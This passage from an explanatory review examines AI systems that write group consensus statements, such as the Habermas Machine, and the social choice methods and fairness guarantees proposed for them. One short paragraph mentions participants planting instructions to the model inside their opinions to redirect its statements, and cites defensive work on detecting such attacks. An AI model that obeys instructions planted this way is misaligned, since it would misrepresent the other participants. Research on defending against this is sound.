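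This doesn't matter for the mean, since every draft's average rises by the same amount, but it does for the other rules. Adding 4 points to the third resident's scores in the car-free example turns 7, 7, 2 into 7, 7, 6 and 5, 5, 5 into 5, 5, 9. The lowest scores are now 6 and 5, so the egalitarian rule switches to broad expansion. The Nash rule also switches, with scores of 6.65 and 6.08. The resident's preferences haven't changed, but the two rules no longer protect them from the draft they like less. A trained model's scores may still be roughly comparable between residents in practice, but this kind of training doesn't ensure it.

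The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. More varied drafts would help if the drafts were too similar for the choice of rule to matter, and better predictions would help if the current ones misidentified the person the egalitarian rule is meant to protect.

### Is the method fair by design?

The null result is a good reason to doubt any claim that a system with an egalitarian rule protects the person who is worst off. The rule selects, from 16 drafts, the one whose lowest predicted score is highest. In the only experiment to test this, it did not make the least satisfied person any happier. Welfare functions can still be useful, since selection with the utilitarian rule raised both average and minimum agreement. The evidence supports selecting statements by predicted agreement, but not the claim that raising α makes the outcome more equal.

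Blair and Larson object more broadly that fairness enters only after the drafts are written. The language model determines which points the drafts mention and which trade-offs they propose, and the welfare function can only select from the results. If all 16 drafts leave out the resident who needs a car, the egalitarian rule will pick the one that resident is predicted to dislike least.

Others object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation method each encode an idea of what deliberation is for. It also cites Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation understood as people reasoning freely together. On this view, even a rule that worked perfectly would be fair only by the standard its designers picked. For example, a text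 that sets out both sides, and that nobody fully endorses, might better serve a group that wants to understand its disagreement.

### Crowd workers, small groups and polished writing

All the participants were crowd workers in the UK, and Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the diversity of opinion and how far the results apply elsewhere. The system's advantage was clearest at the top of the agreement scale. They suggest that participants may have been so alike that they agreed fairly often anyway. There is less evidence that the system can bring together people whose views are far apart.

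The groups were small partly because Chinchilla's prompt had room for only a handful of opinions. Current models accept far longer inputs, but large groups raise other problems. One person in a group of five is 20% of it and can easily notice if a statement ignores them, whereas a statement for 5,000 participants has no room for everyone's point. Finding the least satisfied participant also means making 5,000 predictions per draft, and the lowest is quite likely to be wrong.

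People may also have agreed with the full system's statements partly because they were well written, since the system received more "excellent" quality ratings than the alternatives. The exclusion test makes it unlikely that writing quality explains all of the results. But people could also have given higher quality ratings to statements they agreed with. The quality filter would then favour popular positions, which it was designed not to do. Bakker and colleagues also warn that confident or authoritative participants could gain more influence over the consensus as a result.

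### Newer models for the same task

The original Chinchilla was a text predictor without instruction training, so it was easier to beat when prompted than a current chatbot would be. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well prompted GPT models write common-ground statements without any special training. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each one and ranked all the statements. A GPT model then received a sample of 20 and wrote a common-ground statement.

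The researchers scored each result by how strong a case any group of voters would have for vetoing it, given the group's size. A score of 0 means no group has such a case. For voters from across the political spectrum, the prompted model scored 0.024 or lower on all six topics. The researchers suspected it would do worse with a one-sided electorate, because developers train these models to suit the general public. When they kept only conservative voters, the score for abortion rose from 0.006 to 0.231, worse than picking one of the voters' statements at random (0.175). Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered the score to 0.107. On the other five topics, the model still did better than random selection.

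A model can therefore write a statement that suits the country but not the group that asked for it, even when the prompt includes that group's own statements. An opinion-conditioned reward model should catch this failure. But all the voters were simulated, and the simulated conservatives may be caricatures, so the size of the effect among real conservatives is uncertain.

*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) tested prompted models with real people, though only with pairs of students writing in Greek. ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba all helped pairs reach agreement, but the proposals from Mistral and Jamba strayed further from what the students had originally said. Two models can therefore be similarly successful at helping people agree but require different amounts of compromise. Bakker and colleagues' ratings would not show this difference, because they measure whether people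 accept a statement, not how far it is from their original position.

Blair and Larson tried to build fairness into the writing itself. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with one person's opinion at a time, and recorded how probable each possible next word would be in a statement that expressed that opinion. Their program then built the consensus statement step by step, always keeping the four partial versions that were best for the least satisfied person. They scored a finished statement of $L$ words or word fragments $a_1,\dots,a_L$ by

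$$\max_i\ \exp\!\left(-\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_i(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\right)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability given person $i$'s opinion. This is the perplexity for the worst-off person. Lower is better, and a value of 3 means that the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among three equally likely words.

On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, the step-by-step search averaged 2.87 (lower is better), compared with 6.35 for selecting the best of four complete drafts, 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine and 15.69 for the original. Blair and Larson think the original may have come last simply because a different language model wrote its statements. The search's improvement is large, but it was optimising the same measure that the researchers used to score it, and the scores involved no human ratings. A text can also be highly probable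 because it is bland. Egalitarian selection did not leave real people more satisfied, and it is still unknown whether an egalitarian search would.

Participants can also try to manipulate the system by including instructions to the model in their opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) combines detection of these attacks with reinforcement learning to make a model's consensus statements harder to redirect.

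Researchers have also begun to use agreement predictors in place of participants. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate individual participants' criticisms of a draft. They then used a small predictor, like Bakker and colleagues', to estimate whether people would like the revised statement as much as one based on the real criticisms. With trained imitators, the estimated agreement changed little or not at all. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor doesn't replace asking the participants. They also noticed that the system writing the statements tended to ignore criticisms unlike the rest, so replacing one person's comments with a poor imitation made less difference than replacing everyone's. This makes imitation look safer, but it suggests that a lone dissenter's real comments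 might not have counted for much either.

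## Refining a group statement through critique and voting

People in the 2022 experiments could rate a consensus statement but couldn't tell the system what was wrong with it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) added a round of written criticism and revision. Its system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centres on free and reasoned discussion. The system imitates a mediator who meets each party separately and then proposes something they might all accept, so the participants never speak to one another.

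### From opinions to a final vote

Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The machine produced several candidate statements. For each one, a fine-tuned Chinchilla wrote 16 drafts, as in 2022. A smaller reward model then predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner of this simulated election.
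3. The participants ranked the candidates themselves, and the same voting rule selected a winner from their real rankings.
4. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winning statement.
5. The machine wrote revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the participants ranked these too.
6. The participants chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revision.

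They also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. The table shows what changed from the 2022 system.

| | 2022 system | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Combining predictions | A welfare function combines approval scores | A voting rule combines rankings |
| What participants do with statements | Rate them | Rank them, criticise the winner and vote on the revision |
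| Main comparisons | Simpler versions of the system | Also human mediators, and groups that only read one another's opinions |
| Main measures | Agreement with the statements | Also changes in people's positions, and the weight of minority opinions in the text |

The critiques also help the reward model, which predicts the second set of rankings from each person's opinion and critique together.

### Rankings in place of approval scores

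With rankings, the system no longer has to compare one person's approval scores with another's. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2026 essay by several of the machine's developers, adds that scoring may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike something.

The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares each pair of drafts by counting how many people rank one above the other. This stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose two of five residents put broad expansion of car-free streets first. The other three rank three nearly identical drafts with exemptions above it, but each puts a different one first. If only first choices counted, broad expansion would win with two votes. In head-to-head comparisons, every draft with exemptions beats it by 3 to 2, so one of them wins. If the drafts beat one another in a circle, the method compares chains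 of wins and judges each chain by its weakest win.

However, rankings don't record how strongly people feel. In the earlier example of three residents, broad expansion had approval scores of 7, 7 and 2, and exemptions had 5, 5 and 5. With only two drafts, the Schulze method reduces to a majority vote, so broad expansion wins because two of the three residents rank it first. The method counts every ranking equally and gives no special protection to the resident who needs a car. Any protection for minorities therefore has to come from what the drafts contain and from the critiques.

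### Human mediators and the value of critique

In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the research. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's.

Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons and the mediator's in 44%. They also agreed more with the machine's statements and rated them as better written. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with the mediators' 105, but their lead in agreement remained after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators weren't professionals and this experiment had no critique round, so it doesn't show whether the machine would beat an experienced mediator who could revise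 a draft after hearing objections.

Other experiments tested the critique round. Across 1,047 rounds of discussion, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. So Tessler and colleagues ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the statements. Participants still preferred the statements that drew on their critiques.

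The developers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered most. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the simulated election increased agreement the most, whereas training the writing model had the larger effect in 2022. The small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the researchers prompted without special training. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, so this result is better evidence for training on real rankings than against using current chatbots.

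### What "less divided" means

The researchers measured agreement within a group as the difference between the share of members on each side of the question. A group split 4 to 1 scores 60 percentage points, and one split 3 to 2 scores 20. After the sessions, this difference was about 8 points larger on average. In the first set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

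In a control experiment, members of 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. Their level of agreement didn't change, so seeing other people's opinions doesn't by itself explain why groups converge when they receive a statement. The convergence may not depend on AI, though, because an exploratory analysis found a similar effect in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

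A group can also become less divided because a dissenter gives in. If the lone dissenter in a 4–1 group changes sides, the score rises from 60 to 100. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If people changed sides at random, minorities would tend to grow, because more people in the majority could switch. The tendency to join the majority was therefore probably stronger than it appears from these figures.

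### A citizens' assembly without experts

Most of the participants were crowd workers. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Agreement within groups increased as before. On five of the nine questions, opinion also moved in the same direction across the assembly.

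| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence is weaker for the last three, and opinion on Brexit didn't move at all.

A shared shift could mean that people found the same arguments convincing, or that the model's statements favoured one side. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side of their own median opinion moved further in that direction, and found no significant relationship. This is some evidence against bias but doesn't rule it out, because all the groups used the same model, and a bias that affected them equally would leave few differences between groups to detect. The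 assembly also had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

### The weight of minority opinions

To find out how much the statements reflected minority opinions, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into an embedding. They did the same for a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question, and drew a line between the two. A text's position $x$ on this line shows roughly which side it takes. They then estimated how much weight each opinion would need for a weighted average to match the statement's position:

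$$x_{\text{statement}}\approx\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The minority's weight is the sum of $w_i$ over the people on the smaller side. Suppose four residents' opinions lie at 0.8 and one lies at 0.3. A statement at 0.7 gives the lone resident a weight of 0.2, equal to that resident's share of the group. If the critiques move the statement to 0.65, the weight rises to 0.3.

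In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The standard error was 0.03, so the extra weight is unlikely to be due to chance, although it could be quite small. This is probably because the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects to it, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

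This is good evidence that critiques move a statement along the yes–no line, but it doesn't show that the statement contains what the minority wanted to say. Adding "some residents have serious concerns" could move a text towards "no" without giving any reason. A promise of access for people who can't walk far might matter enormously to a disabled resident but hardly move the text. The line is also a rough guide to what people think, since positions on it explained only 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own views. And because the weights are averages over many groups, the minorities in some groups could have received almost no weight.

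In the experiment with human mediators, 155 people from outside the groups judged the machine's statements to be clearer than the mediators' and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. But these statements hadn't been through a critique round, so we can't tell from this result whether readers would notice the extra weight in the revised ones.

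A group statement can acknowledge a dissenter's view without fully representing it. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a group that discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but came down mainly against it. It proposed encouraging turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. The revision changed only minor details. Four of the five members ended up opposing fines for non-voters, while the fifth still dissented and had stopped contributing before the end. Acknowledging the benefits of compulsory voting could give the dissenter some weight on the yes–no line, even though the statement recommends the opposite of what they want. To represent them more fully, the statement would have to give their reasons or report that someone disagreed.

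The revised statements gave minorities extra weight, but participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority overall, so space in the text is not the same as influence over the group.

### Is agreement the right aim?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine's designers misunderstood Habermas by crediting him with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement when they argue, but a discussion can succeed without reaching it, and any result must stay open to challenge. A system that has to deliver an agreed statement treats irreconcilable differences as a failure. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises doubts about the nature of the agreement such a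 machine generates and about its moral inclusivity.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, since people may endorse it because it fairly records a "settled disagreement". *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* gives the example of a text saying that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another, which could set the agenda for a later discussion. This is a good answer for the method in general, because a developer could instruct the model to write such texts. It is weaker for the version in the experiments, which selected drafts by how highly people would rank them and did nothing to ensure that an important disagreement stayed in the text.

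Palomo Hernández also sees political choices in the rest of the design. As in 2022, a language model generated the questions and the researchers filtered them, so a technology company decided what was open to debate. Palomo Hernández concedes that organisers could let participants choose the questions, so this criticism applies more to the experiments than to the machine. Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine is built on a utilitarian idea of fairness, but this argument relies on the averaged scores of the 2022 system, which the developers have since replaced with rankings.

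The objection to private participation is harder to answer, because it concerns the basic design. Participants never have to justify their opinions to one another or respond to a direct challenge. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra argues that much of the valuable democratic work happens through friction between people, and notes that the study didn't measure whether participants' trust in or respect for one another grew. The developers accept that trust and empathy may suffer, but they also see an advantage in privacy, because people can give unpopular opinions without worrying about others' reactions. In their surveys, participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But people can feel heard by the machine without trusting the other members, and that trust may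 matter more if the group later has to carry out a decision together.

### Statements that pass for unanimous

The voting rule always selects a winner, even if most of the group dislikes every draft. Because the machine often writes in the first person plural, as in "We believe", a reader who sees only the final text could easily assume that everyone agreed with it. To avoid misleading people, an organiser would have to publish the agreement ratings with the statement, including how many people disagreed.

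*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes stronger safeguards. Each statement would include a line about unresolved conflicts, and participants could trace every clause to the contributions behind it. The system would test whether a contribution influenced a clause by rewriting the clause without that contribution and comparing the two versions. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and the group would have to approve the final text in a vote.

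In the paper's invented example, 12 of 200 people in a debate about transport want requirements for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft says only "inclusive design". The similarity between the draft and their contributions is 0.52, below the suggested minimum of 0.7, and one of the 12 people objects and chooses a more specific wording. This process addresses the problem of drafts that mention people's concerns without representing them, but nobody has tested the full proposal, and the 0.7 threshold still needs checking against human judgments. The paper also warns that organisers could show such records selectively to give an appearance of consent, and that the system is inappropriate where participants have no real influence over the outcome.

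### People who stay away

Some people will refuse to let a computer write political statements for them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may object on principle, and the 2026 essay adds that distrust of algorithms could make people less likely to accept the result. The experiments by Tessler and colleagues can't show how common refusal would be, because they include only people who agreed to take part.

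Matching the population by age and region doesn't solve this problem if the people who refuse hold different opinions from others of the same age and region. For example, if drivers are more suspicious of AI than cyclists are, more of them may refuse to take part. A statement on car-free streets could then reflect the views of everyone who took part and still misrepresent the city. An organiser could reduce the bias by offering another way to contribute, such as a meeting with a human mediator.

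Outside raters judged the machine's statements less likely than the mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion. Sætra worries that if people come to see AI as neutral, they may examine its statements less critically.

### Scaling up to a thousand people

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay by the machine's developers, is more cautious about fairness than the original study. Equal votes in the simulated election don't help someone whose preferences the reward model predicts badly, and the essay suggests that bad predictions may be more common for people who write in non-standard English. It acknowledges that the machine had no way to produce a representative set of drafts, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. One proposal is to show participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them. The essay also warns that insincere opinions could distort the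 result, and leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the outcome.

Larger groups make these problems harder to detect. A person can't easily check whether a statement based on thousands of opinions is accurate, and optimising it for broad approval may make it bland. The essay proposes working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table. It would then combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

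Working in stages would make the process easier to check, but it creates a new way for minority views to be lost. If 100 residents, 10% of the total, share a concern, each table may have only one of them. If every table's statement omits that concern, the later stages cannot consider it. To prevent this, the organisers would have to pass on dissenting opinions along with the agreed statements, or group some people by viewpoint. The developers have not tested this method, and their experiments used at most five people per statement.

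### Agents that deliberate for people

Later projects have adapted parts of the machine. The developers' essay cites early evidence that a similar tool can improve the fact-checking notes that users write on the social network X. On *Habermolt*, a public website, an AI agent interviews a user, stores what it learns in a text file called its memory, and then joins discussions on the user's behalf, so the user doesn't need to be present. The agents write opinions, may propose group statements, and rank all the proposals. The Schulze method then selects a winner. When a new statement arrives, the system places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

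Agents' opinions in the same deliberation were more alike when written from memory (average cosine similarity 0.745) than when the agents first interviewed their users about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". The size of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who ask for an interview may have more distinctive views. But longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the model's own tendencies replaced some of the users' views. If so, the agents would agree more easily than their users would.

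The researchers compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two model judges scored how well each statement represented the agents' opinions and how useful it would be to a policymaker. Habermolt's statements did best on representation but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on usefulness, while those from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers see a trade-off between representation and usefulness, because a statement that names a deadline or a responsible body is likely to lose some supporters. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the judges disagreed. On representation, one judge preferred the specific statements to an ordinary single-model summary only 26% of the time, while the other preferred them 87% of the time.

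Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email prompts them to review an action that may have misrepresented them. But of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many may never have checked. Correcting the memory affects only future contributions, so opinions the agent has already submitted to other deliberations continue to count until the user finds and edits each one.

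## Fairness guarantees from social choice theory

The Habermas Machine writes one statement per group. There is evidence that minorities get a fair share of weight in these statements on average, but not that they do in every group. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, seek guarantees that hold for every group.

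### Why one statement may not be enough

The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, follows majorities. Chooi and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model writes 99 neutral summaries that voters regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, however many neutral alternatives there are.

They propose a proportional veto instead. A group with a share $s$ of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share $1-s$ of the alternatives to it. For example, the 20% of residents who want to keep car access as it is could block a statement if they all ranked more than 80% of the alternatives above it. Each alternative is weighted by how often the model would write it, so a small group can easily block a rare insult. With a small tolerance for error, at least one statement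 always remains unblocked. In simulated elections, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a group had a strong case for blocking.

A veto protects people from the statements they dislike most, but it doesn't put their opinion into the text. If some residents want to close the streets and others want them open, a statement that nobody vetoes may have little content. A slate of statements can express both positions plainly.

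### Choosing a slate for nine people

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for writing such slates. They proved what the procedure would guarantee if a language model answered its two kinds of query perfectly, then tested how well a real model answers them.

A discriminative query predicts how highly person $i$ would rate statement $\alpha$, written $u_i(\alpha)$. A generative query takes a group $S$ and a number $r$, and asks for the statement whose $r$-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible:

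$$\arg\max_{\alpha}\ \text{the } r\text{-th largest of } \{u_i(\alpha): i\in S\}$$

The model looks for a text that everyone can accept if $r$ is the size of the group, but only has to please one person if $r$ is 1.

To choose $k$ statements for $n$ people, the procedure repeats three steps $k$ times:

1. Ask for the statement whose $n/k$-th highest rating among the remaining people is highest.
2. Match that statement to the $n/k$ remaining people who would rate it highest.
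3. Remove those people.

Suppose a slate of three statements must represent nine residents' views on car-free streets, with each statement representing three residents. The table shows invented ratings from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Each of 3 cyclists | Each of 3 bus passengers | Each of 3 drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the whole centre to cars | 6 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| Close some streets and add buses | 3 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
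| Close streets, with exemptions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Keep current access | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

In the first round, closing the whole centre has the best third-highest rating, a 6, so it joins the slate and the cyclists leave. Among the remaining six residents, keeping current access has the best third-highest rating, a 5, so it joins the slate and the drivers leave. The bus passengers then get the statement on buses, which they rate 4. The compromise on exemptions doesn't make the slate, although it is the best single statement for the least satisfied resident. If the council had chosen the three statements with the highest total ratings, it would have included the compromise and left out the drivers' position.

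### Balanced justified representation

The drivers' claim to a statement rests on a principle from elections for committees. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014), a group of $n/k$ voters "deserves" a representative if its members all approve of the same candidate. Fish and colleagues adapted this to ratings and called the result balanced justified representation. It requires a way of matching people to statements, written $\omega$, in which every statement gets an equal number of people, give or take one. The slate then passes if there is no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ for which

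$$|S|\ge \frac nk,\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta \ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\ \text{ for every } i\in S$$

The slate with the highest totals fails this test. The three drivers are a third of the nine people, which is enough to claim one of the three statements. They would all rate "keep current access" 5, but they rate nothing on the slate above 3. Two drivers would have no claim, however strongly they felt.

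The equal matching stops small groups from getting too many statements. Suppose the slate had one statement in favour of closing the centre and two versions of "keep current access", and six of the nine residents approved only of the first. The 2014 rule would allow this slate because everyone approves of something on it. Under the balanced rule, only three of the six can be matched to the statement they like. The other three are matched to one they reject, so they can demand another statement they approve of. The three residents outside this group of six are therefore entitled to only one of the three statements. Neither rule explicitly requires the statements to differ, so *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) introduces a version that also promotes diversity.

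The procedure always passes when the model answers perfectly. If every member of a group of at least $n/k$ people would rate some statement at $\theta$ or higher, the generative query could return that statement as long as none of them has left. Whatever it does return must therefore have at least $n/k$ ratings of $\theta$ or higher, so the first member of the group to leave gets a statement they rate at $\theta$ or higher. This holds for every possible statement, including those that no participant thought of.

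But the guarantee is only certain to help that first member, and the rest of the group could be matched to statements they dislike. A stronger rule would forbid any slate if every member of a large enough group would prefer an alternative. Fish and colleagues show that this rule is sometimes impossible to satisfy. In their example with six people and six possible statements, every slate of three leaves some pair who would both prefer an alternative.

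The procedure also needs the model to consider many people at once. Suppose a slate of five statements must represent 10,000 people. If each generative query can cover at most 1,600 of them, no procedure can guarantee balanced justified representation, however many queries it makes. If queries can cover slightly more people, a procedure may still need an impractical number of them. These proofs use artificial cases in which every small group has its own favourite statement that nobody else likes. If opinions are more orderly, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the population, but the required sample size grows with the fourth power of the slate's length, so doubling the slate multiplies the sample by about 16.

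### A trial on abortion

The researchers predicted each person's ratings by giving a GPT model that person's survey answers and ratings of some example statements. In an early test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, the predictions were typically within one step of the real rating on a five-point scale, though they tended not to fall at the extremes.

Writing statements was harder. The program first grouped people with similar opinions, then asked the model for a statement that the least satisfied member of a group would accept. It did this for several groups and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. In a test on random groups of four people, statements were compared by the predicted rating of the least satisfied member. One generated statement beat all four members' own statements 61.1% of the time, and the best of four generated statements did so 79.0% of the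 time. A statement no better than the members' own would win about 20% of the time. However, the same model helped to write the statements and to predict their ratings.

For the main trial, in August 2024, the researchers surveyed 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and vote in the 2020 presidential election, and generated five statements on abortion policy from their answers. Three statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents, chosen in the same way, then rated how well each statement captured their views, from 0 to 6. The researchers assigned 20 of these people to each statement so that the average rating people gave their assigned statement was as high as possible.

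| | Procedure's slate | Slate written directly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" represented (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" represented (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" represented (below 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 people | 9 people |

This is strong evidence that five statements can represent most people's views on a familiar issue. It is weaker evidence that the procedure is responsible, because GPT-4o did almost as well when it was given all 100 responses and asked for five statements. The last row of the table reports a test of the guarantee. A group has a shared objection if, for every member, the same statement from the other slate is rated at or above some level and the member's matched statement is rated below it. Balanced justified representation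 is violated only if such a group has at least 20 people. Neither slate had a group that large, so both passed. But the researchers could test each slate against only five alternative statements, while the theorem covers all possible ones.

### Paying for statements by the word

With a fixed number of statements, someone has to choose that number in advance, and nothing limits how long the statements are. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a successor with the same main title, gave each statement a cost equal to its length in words and set a budget for the whole slate. A group can claim a statement if its share of the population is at least the statement's share of the budget. With $n$ people, a budget of $B$ words and a statement of cost $c(\alpha)$, this means

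$$|S|\ \ge\ \frac{c(\alpha)\,n}{B}$$

In one example, nine people share an opinion and one person holds the opposite. If the slate gives each side a statement of the same length, the two opinions look equally common. The new rule instead gives the majority 90 words of a 100-word slate and the dissenter 10.

The new procedure starts at the highest approval level and uses the model to generate statements of different lengths. Longer statements need more supporters. When a statement has enough supporters at that level for its length, the procedure adds it to the slate and removes those people from later rounds. When no statement qualifies, the procedure moves down a level. The procedure itself therefore determines whether the word budget goes to a few long statements or many short ones.

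### What remains when the model errs

The original theorem assumed perfect queries. Boehmer and colleagues describe the model's errors with four numbers:

- $\beta$ is the most by which any predicted rating can be wrong.
- $\gamma$ is the number of supporters a generated statement finds, as a fraction of the most that any statement could find.
- $\delta$ is how far those supporters' ratings may fall below the requested level.
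- $\mu$ is the fraction of the allowed length that the model really makes use of, since GPT-4o often writes less than it is asked to.

With these errors, a group has to be $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times as large before the guarantee applies to it. Even then, it ensures only that at least one member gets a statement rated no more than $2\beta+\delta$ levels below the one they all wanted. The prediction error $\beta$ counts twice because the model can underrate the statement the group wants and overrate the one a member gets instead.

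Suppose there is room for five equally long statements to represent 100 people, who rate statements from 1 to 6. If the model is perfect, whenever 20 people would all give the same statement a 6, at least one of them gets a statement they rate 6. If β and δ are 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, the group needs 28 members and the guaranteed rating falls from 6 to 3.

The formal guarantee can disappear because β has to cover the worst prediction, not the average one. On a six-level scale, if the model could misjudge even one rating by three levels, $2\beta$ would be 6 and the guarantee would no longer rule anything out. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee less than $2\beta+\delta$ with queries of this quality. In simulations with 60 artificial participants and random errors, though, their procedure did much better than the worst case.

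They then tested it with GPT-4o on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates were limited to about 160 words. GPT-4o also predicted how the reviewers and residents would have rated the statements, because the researchers couldn't ask them. The procedure averaged 3.39 to 3.87 out of 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. For reviews of an obesity drug, its lead over two of these methods could be due to chance, and one of the two didn't use the reviews.

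To look for violations, the researchers sampled 100 other statements for each dataset. Between 5% and 19% of them gave some group a valid claim against the procedure's slate, compared with 13% to 68% for the simpler methods. With perfect queries, none would have. The true violation rate may be higher, because the 100 statements came from the procedure's discarded drafts, so the test couldn't detect violations involving opinions that were never drafted.

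The scores are also doubtful. To avoid favouring their own method, the researchers had GPT-4o predict ratings one way for the procedure and another way for the evaluation. The two sets of predictions had a relatively low correlation, so they can't both be accurate.

### Building a statement token by token

Both procedures address fairness only after the model has written its drafts. Blair and Larson instead apply fairness rules as the model writes. They treat writing as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each one depends only on the current state. The state is the text so far, and each choice adds a token (a word or part of a word).

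A policy $\pi_i$ represents each person. It is a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and it gives every possible next token a probability. A finished statement's utility for person $i$ is the product of these probabilities:

$$U_i(X)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_i(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

In Blair and Larson's example, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear. After "We should", both policies give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. They then give "with a diverse portfolio" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so the complete statement has utilities of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

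| Statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diverse portfolio is best for both people, so any sensible rule would choose it. Choosing is harder when one person's best statement is another's worst, and Blair and Larson propose a lottery for these cases.

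### A fair lottery between two statements

Suppose two people give statement A a utility of 0.9 and statement B a utility of 0.1, and a third person does the reverse. If the program publishes A with probability $p$, the expected utility is $0.1+0.8p$ for each of the first two people and $0.9-0.8p$ for the third. Nash welfare is the product of the three:

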